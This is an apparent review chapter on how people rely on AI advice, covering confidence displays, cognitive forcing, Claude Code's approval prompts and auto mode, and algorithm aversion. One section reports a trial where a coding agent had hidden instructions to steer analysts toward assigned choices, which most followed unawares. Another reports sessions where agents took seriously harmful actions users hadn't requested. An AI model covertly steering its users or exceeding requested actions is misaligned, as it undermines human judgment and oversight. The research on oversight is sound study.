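The study can't show whether displaying confidence is better than not displaying it, because every participant saw labels. The matching and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, some of which may have been harder to correct.

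Fregosi and colleagues also discuss an earlier finding that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes makes people more accurate. This can happen when people reject too much good advice, since exaggeration leads them to accept more of it. But they will also accept more bad advice, and in medicine the harm from that could outweigh the benefit.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots usually don't show a confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The 301 participants never saw these probabilities. They read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and mostly estimated the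 chance that each answer was right.

Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four (AUC 0.75 to 0.78). Readers of the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about six times in ten (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal confidence contained information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

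On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how accurate the answers were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, while readers may have expected a more typical success rate. That would not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty or was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

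Steyvers and colleagues used these ratings to simulate a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence, keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In those ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in this research used such a chatbot, so readers might respond differently if it often said it was unsure.

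Knowing when to doubt the model would not have helped these readers answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. To benefit from that knowledge, they would have needed another source or the option of saying "I don't know".

Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Suppose two models each lack the answer to 20 of 100 questions. If the first guesses on half of those, it will give about ten wrong answers. If the second guesses on 5% of them, it will give about one. The first model could easily mislead someone who has learned to trust every answer from the second.

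Agents must also decide when to act, check their work or ask for help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that traditional measures such as expected calibration error miss many of the failures that result from these decisions.

### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and the model may be confident in some but not others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show users this confidence in more detail. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web before accepting or rejecting each answer.

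One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
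| One score per step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Highlighting words made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by about six percentage points each, so they relied on the model more without getting better at judging it. The smaller difference with a single score could be due to chance. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

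Participants checked answers less when they saw a score for each step. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess the answer without outside sources. It may also have discouraged checking just by looking thorough. People who checked less were no less accurate, but checking less is risky for medical questions if the scores are unreliable.

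The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also used different kinds of scores. For whole answers and steps, the model estimated its own uncertainty. For words, the researchers used the probability of each word, which can be low for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, "illness" may get a low probability because "disease" would fit equally well. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that the differences are realistic because developers would also use a different method for each level.

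### Explaining a system's limits in advance

A developer can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. Every image came with scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

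Beforehand, one group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unsure predictions, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with the AI's performance.

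Learning about this weakness affected ratings of individual predictions inconsistently. Compared with seeing no examples, it made a significant difference to the calibration of trust on three of six performance measures, and to the calibration of estimated accuracy on four. It had no clear effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for people's existing readiness to trust AI.

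Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so this fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people learn little about an adviser's reliability without feedback.

Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but the set would explain much of the variation even if nobody had. If everyone's trust were 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated and those whose AI was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points, so the set would explain all of the variation. The set's effect on trust itself is a better guide, and it explained only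 about 6% of the variation in trust.

### What an ideal user could achieve

When a display doesn't help, either people are using it badly or it contains too little useful information. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, which they use to split the loss from poor reliance, can help distinguish the two. For every combination of information on the screen, this ideal user knows whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues call the ideal user's expected score the benchmark. The baseline is the better of the scores from always following the AI and never following it. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that deciding case by case whether to follow the AI can add to the score.

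Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The screen shows whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Low | 40 | 12 | 28 |

Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. The ideal user follows it only when its confidence is high, which gives 48 + 28 = 76. The labels can therefore increase the number of right answers by up to 16.

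Now suppose that a real user follows the AI on 50 of the high-confidence questions and 20 of the low-confidence ones, and can't tell the questions apart in any other way. Her expected score is

50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 62.

She followed the AI 70 times, while the ideal user followed it 60 times. The best way to follow it 70 times would be to accept all 60 high-confidence answers and only ten low-confidence ones, for a score of 48 + 3 + 21 = 72. Her loss of 14 points then has two parts:

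- Reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is 76 − 72 = 4.
- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions, is 72 − 62 = 10.

Persuading her to trust the AI a little less would recover at most four points. To recover the other ten, she would have to pay more attention to the labels. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 16 points available, giving 25% and 62.5%, so that different experiments are easier to compare.

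If the AI were instead right on 60% of the disagreements at both confidence levels, the ideal user would also score 60, so an experiment would find no improvement from the labels, however carefully people read them. This may be what happened with the medical questions, because Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, and they note that language models are often overconfident.

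Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this lowered their scores only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not reduce that loss.

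In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people look for fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal user could hardly improve on it, so the task was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to about as much reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but less discrimination loss.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as if the ideal user could have known them, which makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

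### Showing confidence or making people think first

Raees and Papangelis summarise which methods improved appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. They list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, and do the same for explanations based on examples or on the features that influenced the AI. They list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, as having a positive effect. But they cite only one experiment for uncertainty and one for cognitive forcing, and the two experiments had more similar results than these labels suggest.

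In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and showed about half of them the AI's confidence in its predictions. The confidence scores were well calibrated. Ten of the 20 predictions averaged 60% confidence, and six of those were right. The other ten averaged 90%, and nine were right. People who saw the scores accepted fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

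The confidence scores may have had limited potential to improve users' decisions, because even the low-confidence predictions were right more often than not. An ideal user would reject one only if she had good reason to think her own answer was better. Many participants may have taken a 60% score as a warning, even though the prediction was still more likely to be right than their own guess.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a message about its confidence whenever it was unsure. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before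 they saw the advice.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain.

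In both experiments, people accepted wrong advice less often but were no more accurate overall. Raees and Papangelis classify this result as no effect for confidence scores and as a positive effect for cognitive forcing. Either label can be reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to catch the AI's errors or to get more answers right, but the different labels aren't evidence that cognitive forcing works better than confidence scores.

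The meal experiment is a fairer comparison because it tested both methods on the same task. People who saw the confidence message did no better than those who saw only an explanation, while those who had to think first resisted wrong advice more often than the other two groups taken together. This supports making people think first, at least for catching errors. It is weaker evidence against confidence scores in general, since the experiment tested only one kind of message with a simulated AI.

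Other findings conflict because studies compare different things. Fregosi and colleagues found a large benefit because they compared helpful labels with misleading ones, whereas Ma and colleagues compared calibrated scores with no scores. People also over-rely on an AI less when getting the right answer is clearly worth the effort of checking, as Raees and Papangelis note.

People's self-confidence can also affect the result, because someone who is wrongly sure of her answer may reject good advice whatever its score. In the income task, people with poorly calibrated confidence in their own answers made more errors both when the advice was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Some of this may reflect ability, since people who are bad at a task will make more errors of both kinds. But in a later experiment, Ma and colleagues helped people calibrate their self-confidence.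 These participants rejected good advice less often and became more accurate, though they accepted bad advice as often as before.

Ma and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues also asked people to answer first, as part of the judge-advisor design, so their participants had already had to think before they saw any confidence score. Chatbot users normally see the answer straight away, so the same scores could have a larger effect on them, good or bad.

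Cognitive forcing also has drawbacks. Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% on the complete task of removing one ingredient and choosing another. Those who enjoy it less went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

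## Approving and following a coding agent

Cognitive forcing makes people stop before they accept an AI's advice. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it can similarly ask for the user's approval before it acts. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default to approve these actions one at a time. Anthropic can study records of users' approvals, rejections and interruptions, but these records seldom show whether the user was right.

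### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. In a session with full auto-approval, the agent works without asking for the user's approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
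|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The logs behind the first row record auto-approval, which is a form of reliance, but they don't measure trust. Anthropic thinks growing trust explains the rise in auto-approval because the rise is gradual. On this view, users see the agent succeed, expect it to succeed again, and stop checking each step. But the average could also rise gradually if each user switched to auto-approval just once, at a different time.

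The second row suggests that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can stop a bad action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users haven't given up oversight. Its analysis of why people interrupt, based on a sample of 500,000 interruptions, gives this some support. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had received enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Many interruptions therefore correct the agent, but others have little to do with catching mistakes.

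A higher interruption rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer attention either. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so less than once per 200. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, though this is a problem only if many of those turns needed interrupting.

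Preference and habit could explain much of the change, even if users' trust stayed the same. New users start with manual approval because it is the default, and some may always have wanted fewer prompts but taken a while to change the setting. Convenience also seems to matter among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes, but they also involve so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

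The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 go on to complete 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% among new users to 43% among those who remain, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

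Choosing between these explanations would require following the same people over time, asking them about their trust and recording how well the agent performed. Anthropic's data on its own staff come a little closer to this because they include a measure of the agent's performance. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff relied on the agent more as it became more trustworthy, as calibrated users would. But a language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the timing of the two changes doesn't show that one caused the other.

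### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove over-reliance

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic concludes that many users approve individual actions by reflex.

That may be true, but a high approval rate is also what careful users would produce if nearly all requests were safe. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. Someone who refused those ten and nothing else would approve 99.9%. These two invented users both approve 97%:

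| User | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 9,990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Refuses 300 at random | 0.3 on average | 299.7 on average | 97% |

The first user rejects every dangerous command and also some harmless ones, perhaps because she wants the work done differently. The second approves almost every dangerous command. Dangerous commands are so rare that how people handle them has almost no effect on the overall approval rate.

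The difference between how often users reject plans (39%) and individual actions (3%) doesn't settle the question either. A perfect judge would reject the same shares if those were how many needed changes. A plan can easily differ from what the user had in mind, and users may reject it only to ask for a revision. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they would overlook a dangerous command.

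### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different.

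Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The other 910 approved it when they should have rejected it, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The sample is large enough that the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is narrow, at roughly 12% to 16%.

Claude Code's users reject about 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers did too, they were over four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. That would mean they could tell the two kinds apart a little, though they approved most of both. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

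The share of testers who refused the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. This drop may reflect fatigue, but tiring during the session can't be the main reason people missed the command, because about 83% approved it even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed the command at any point.

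The decline also means that the 13.6% catch rate depends on how many testers saw the dangerous command early and how many saw it late. Longer sessions would probably have produced a lower rate. Anthropic has separately reported that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, which means many of them see far more prompts than the testers did.

Reading each approval prompt may not seem worth the effort. If each takes ten seconds to read and one in 10,000 is for a dangerous command, a user would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command she caught. That could be worthwhile if the command would delete a company's database, but she spends the time now and may never encounter such a command. Automation bias among pilots and clinicians has a similar explanation, since people stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

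Some participants may have been inattentive, but others may have read the command without understanding it, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in one place and as developers in another. Teaching people to recognise dangerous commands would help those who didn't understand the command but not those who never read the prompt. Researchers could distinguish the two groups by asking participants, right after they approve a command, what it would have done.

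### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The code wasn't theirs, a mistake would have no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. Real threats can be much harder to see. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, gives the example of a malicious package that the agent installs as a routine step before running tests. Someone who read that request carefully might still approve it.

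The real refusal rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. But manual approval could be a dependable safeguard only if the artificial setting caused most of the failures.

Weaker evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check reviewed the agent's actions instead. Approving each action didn't prevent all such harm, but the comparison doesn't show that manual approval is worse, because users chose their own settings. Careful people may keep manual approval on for their riskiest work, which would produce more harmful actions under any system. The figures also depend on a language model's grading of how serious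 the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

### Avoiding the prompts

Many users avoided the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had set up a standing permission for some commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Hospital staff likewise learn to dismiss alerts that rarely matter.

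A quarter of sessions can come from fewer than a quarter of users. In a group of ten, one user who always works without prompts and has three times as many sessions as each of the others accounts for 25% of all sessions. Working without prompts also isn't always careless. Someone working on a copy of a project that she can easily restore has little to lose, while someone connected to a company's live database has a great deal to lose, but the log shows the same setting for both.

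Avoiding approval requests also affects what the approval rate measures. Suppose a user rejects one action, approves 40, and lets the agent take another 60 under a standing permission. Her approval rate is 98% (40 of 41 requests), but she never saw 60 of the 100 actions the agent took. Standing permissions should also lower the approval rate, because they mostly remove routine requests and leave the more doubtful ones. Yet Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93% in March, and the rate had risen to 97% in August. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal.

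### The new default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The change took effect on 14 August, and the documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default. An October update extended the plan to most other Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval.

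The results on the planted commands were a main argument for the change. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check or the testers would have stopped a safe one.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of the comparison, which it designed and published in the article announcing the change. An agent that asks less often is more pleasant to use and can work for longer, and the company reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. This doesn't make the count of 143 refusals wrong, but other researchers should repeat the test with different commands and with programmers working on their own projects.

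Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, and thinks the new default is better, though he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that safety depends less on someone noticing a bad action.

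The study also didn't cover asking people to approve only the few actions that could do serious damage, instead of every action or none. If prompts were limited to those actions, people might read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense only if they pay more attention to occasional important requests than to frequent routine ones. The high rejection rate for plans suggests they might, but the study didn't test this.

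Now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code, researchers will find the logs harder to interpret. Vonk (2026), who had chosen the mode himself in June, observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Before August, users who stopped approving each action had chosen to do so, though trust was only one possible reason. Now they may simply never have opened the settings. A jump in auto-approval after August would therefore be almost no evidence about trust.

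### Analysts whose agent took sides

Approving a planted command reveals over-reliance because everyone should refuse it, but many of the decisions people make with an agent have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

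In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, reported a randomised trial of this assumption with 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, all of which a competent analyst could defend:

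| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

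For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. On the four analytical decisions, they chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

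### How random assignment measures influence

Analysts who chose what the agent recommended might have preferred it anyway. Random assignment solves this problem even when researchers don't know the analysts' original preferences. Suppose 70% would choose yield per hectare on their own, and the agent favours that measure for a random half of the analysts and the other measure for the rest. If the agent had no influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would agree with it, an average of 50%. The average would be the same if the original preference were 90% or 20%.

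The size of the effect comes from comparing the two groups:

effect = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B.

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated this at 72 percentage points across the four decisions, which fits the 86%, since 86 − 14 = 72. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of the agent's position, that position decided the outcome in 72% of cases. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice whichever side the agent took. Half of those choices, or 14% of all cases, matched the agent's position by chance, which accounts for the rest of the 86%.

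This method avoids the judge-advisor design's risk of anchoring people on their own first answer. But it gives only an average, so nobody can tell which analysts the agent swayed.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article whose title means "Experts follow the agent without noticing", reports that when the agent argued against a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The agent's estimated effect on switching in the trial was 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed with them. In most decisions (77%), however, the agent gave its view first, and in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

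The agent's position had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already influenced the results on which the analysts based their recommendation. For example, a programme that raises both yields and costs looks better when measured by yield per hectare than by yield per unit of cost. The positions that the coin flips assigned on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This was an exploratory analysis of 50 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

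### What the analysts said about the agent

Afterward, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No analyst suspected that someone had assigned the agent its positions. Turner infers that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

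The result is a good reason not to rely on such accounts, but it doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The researchers asked them to justify their choices, and people normally justify a choice by giving reasons without saying where they got them. An analyst who learned a good argument from a textbook would probably repeat it without mentioning the book. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along without thinking. Either can lead to the same choice and the same explanation.

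### When following the agent is not an error

Neither option was wrong in this trial, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated, and an analyst who followed the agent every time was not over-relying on it by the usual definition. If she had no preference between two sound methods, accepting a reasoned suggestion saved time without reducing accuracy. Many of the analysts were also new to farming, so they had some reason to follow the agent's suggestions.

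The closest thing to an error in the trial would be an analyst recommending a policy that contradicted their own estimate of the programme's effect. The agent's position raised the share of analysts who did this by 23 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

Following an agent can be harmless for each analyst but still cause a problem when many do it. Suppose ten analysts study the programme independently, and half conclude that the cooperative should expand it while half would end it. The cooperative learns that the answer depends on the method. If all ten follow the same agent, the cooperative receives ten matching reports and may conclude that the evidence is strong. This could happen even if nobody tells the agent to take sides. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91%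 of runs.

Clients also treat an expert's signature as a sign of independent judgment. When the expert follows the agent, clients get less independent judgment than they think, even if the analysis is sound. A reviewer who checks a sound analysis only for mistakes won't notice this.

The 86% figure may not apply to ordinary use. The agent had instructions to argue for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The study used synthetic data and only one task, and almost a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic also ran this study, but the result is awkward for a company that sells coding agents, so its commercial interest is less of a concern than with the planted commands. The trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether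 a confident colleague who spoke first would have influenced the analysts as much.

KIberblick advises users to write down which way they lean before asking the agent, and to ask for the best argument on the other side. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to know how the conclusion would change under different choices. The four analytical decisions in the farming study have only 16 combinations, and a coding agent could run them all. If every combination leads to the same recommendation, it matters little who chose the method. If the recommendations differ, the analyst needs to make the decisions that change them herself.

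## Forecasts and alerts that people stop heeding

People sometimes reject automated advice that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which statistical formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% better than human forecasters on average, yet people often chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and tested whether it comes from seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

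### Forecasters who saw a model make mistakes

In their first experiment, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used past students' applications to predict each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their errors, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

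The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model paid better. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even if they had also seen their own. The published test statistic implies that the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower among those who had seen both sets of forecasts than among those who had not seen the model's.

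Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| Practice forecasts seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

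Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and it then missed by 22 percentiles. Their mistake was to choose their own forecasts, which were even less accurate, and the practice round made the difference hard to see. Over the ten paid forecasts, the model would have earned $1.78 and the participants $1.38, which means the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. At those rates, a participant who counted close forecasts in the practice round would have seen two or three from the model and about two of her own.

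In a larger experiment, 1,036 people online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half of theirs. By the same calculation, seeing both sets of forecasts reduced the share choosing the model by about 15 percentage points. Aversion was therefore weaker in this experiment, where the model's advantage was much easier to notice, though the two experiments also differed in their participants and payment rules.

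### Forecasts that people can adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018) reports three more experiments by the same researchers. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, but some could modify the algorithm's forecasts. Those who could, even if only slightly, were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and their forecasts were better as a result.

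If the admissions officers could move each of the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles, their adjustments would raise the average error by at most two percentiles, even if every one went the wrong way. Rejecting the model altogether raised it by 4.5 percentiles.

The finding gives designers an easy way to increase use of an algorithm, but it doesn't show that people became better at judging it. Letting people make adjustments that barely matter might make them equally willing to use a bad algorithm. Tight limits on adjustments also prevent useful corrections when a person has information the model lacks, such as that an applicant was ill during an exam.

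### Why other experiments found a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found an apparently opposite effect in *Algorithm appreciation*. Participants estimated quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimates. They moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

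The two results mostly fit together because the researchers asked different questions. Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. Among Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, those who had not seen the model's forecasts were also more confident in the model than in themselves. People seem to expect a lot from an unfamiliar algorithm and to think less of it after seeing it make errors, as participants did with the chatbot that gave wrong answers in the experiments with feedback.

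People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this comparison was between separate experiments.

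The same person can look both appreciative of algorithms and averse to them, depending on how researchers measure reliance. Suppose she gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a human's advice a weight of 0.3. She prefers the algorithm to the human adviser, but she still gives her own first estimate a weight of 0.6 when the algorithm advises her. If she had to use either her own forecasts or the algorithm's for every case, she would probably choose her own. If she could adjust the algorithm's forecasts, she wouldn't have to choose between them.

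Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this made their predictions less accurate. Under-reliance may therefore be most common among experts, who are also the most likely to receive automated advice at work.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospital software interrupts clinicians with warnings about allergies, doses and drug combinations. The clinician can accept the warning or override it, usually by choosing a reason from a list. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it logs many thousands of real decisions, a kind of data that studies of chatbots rarely have.

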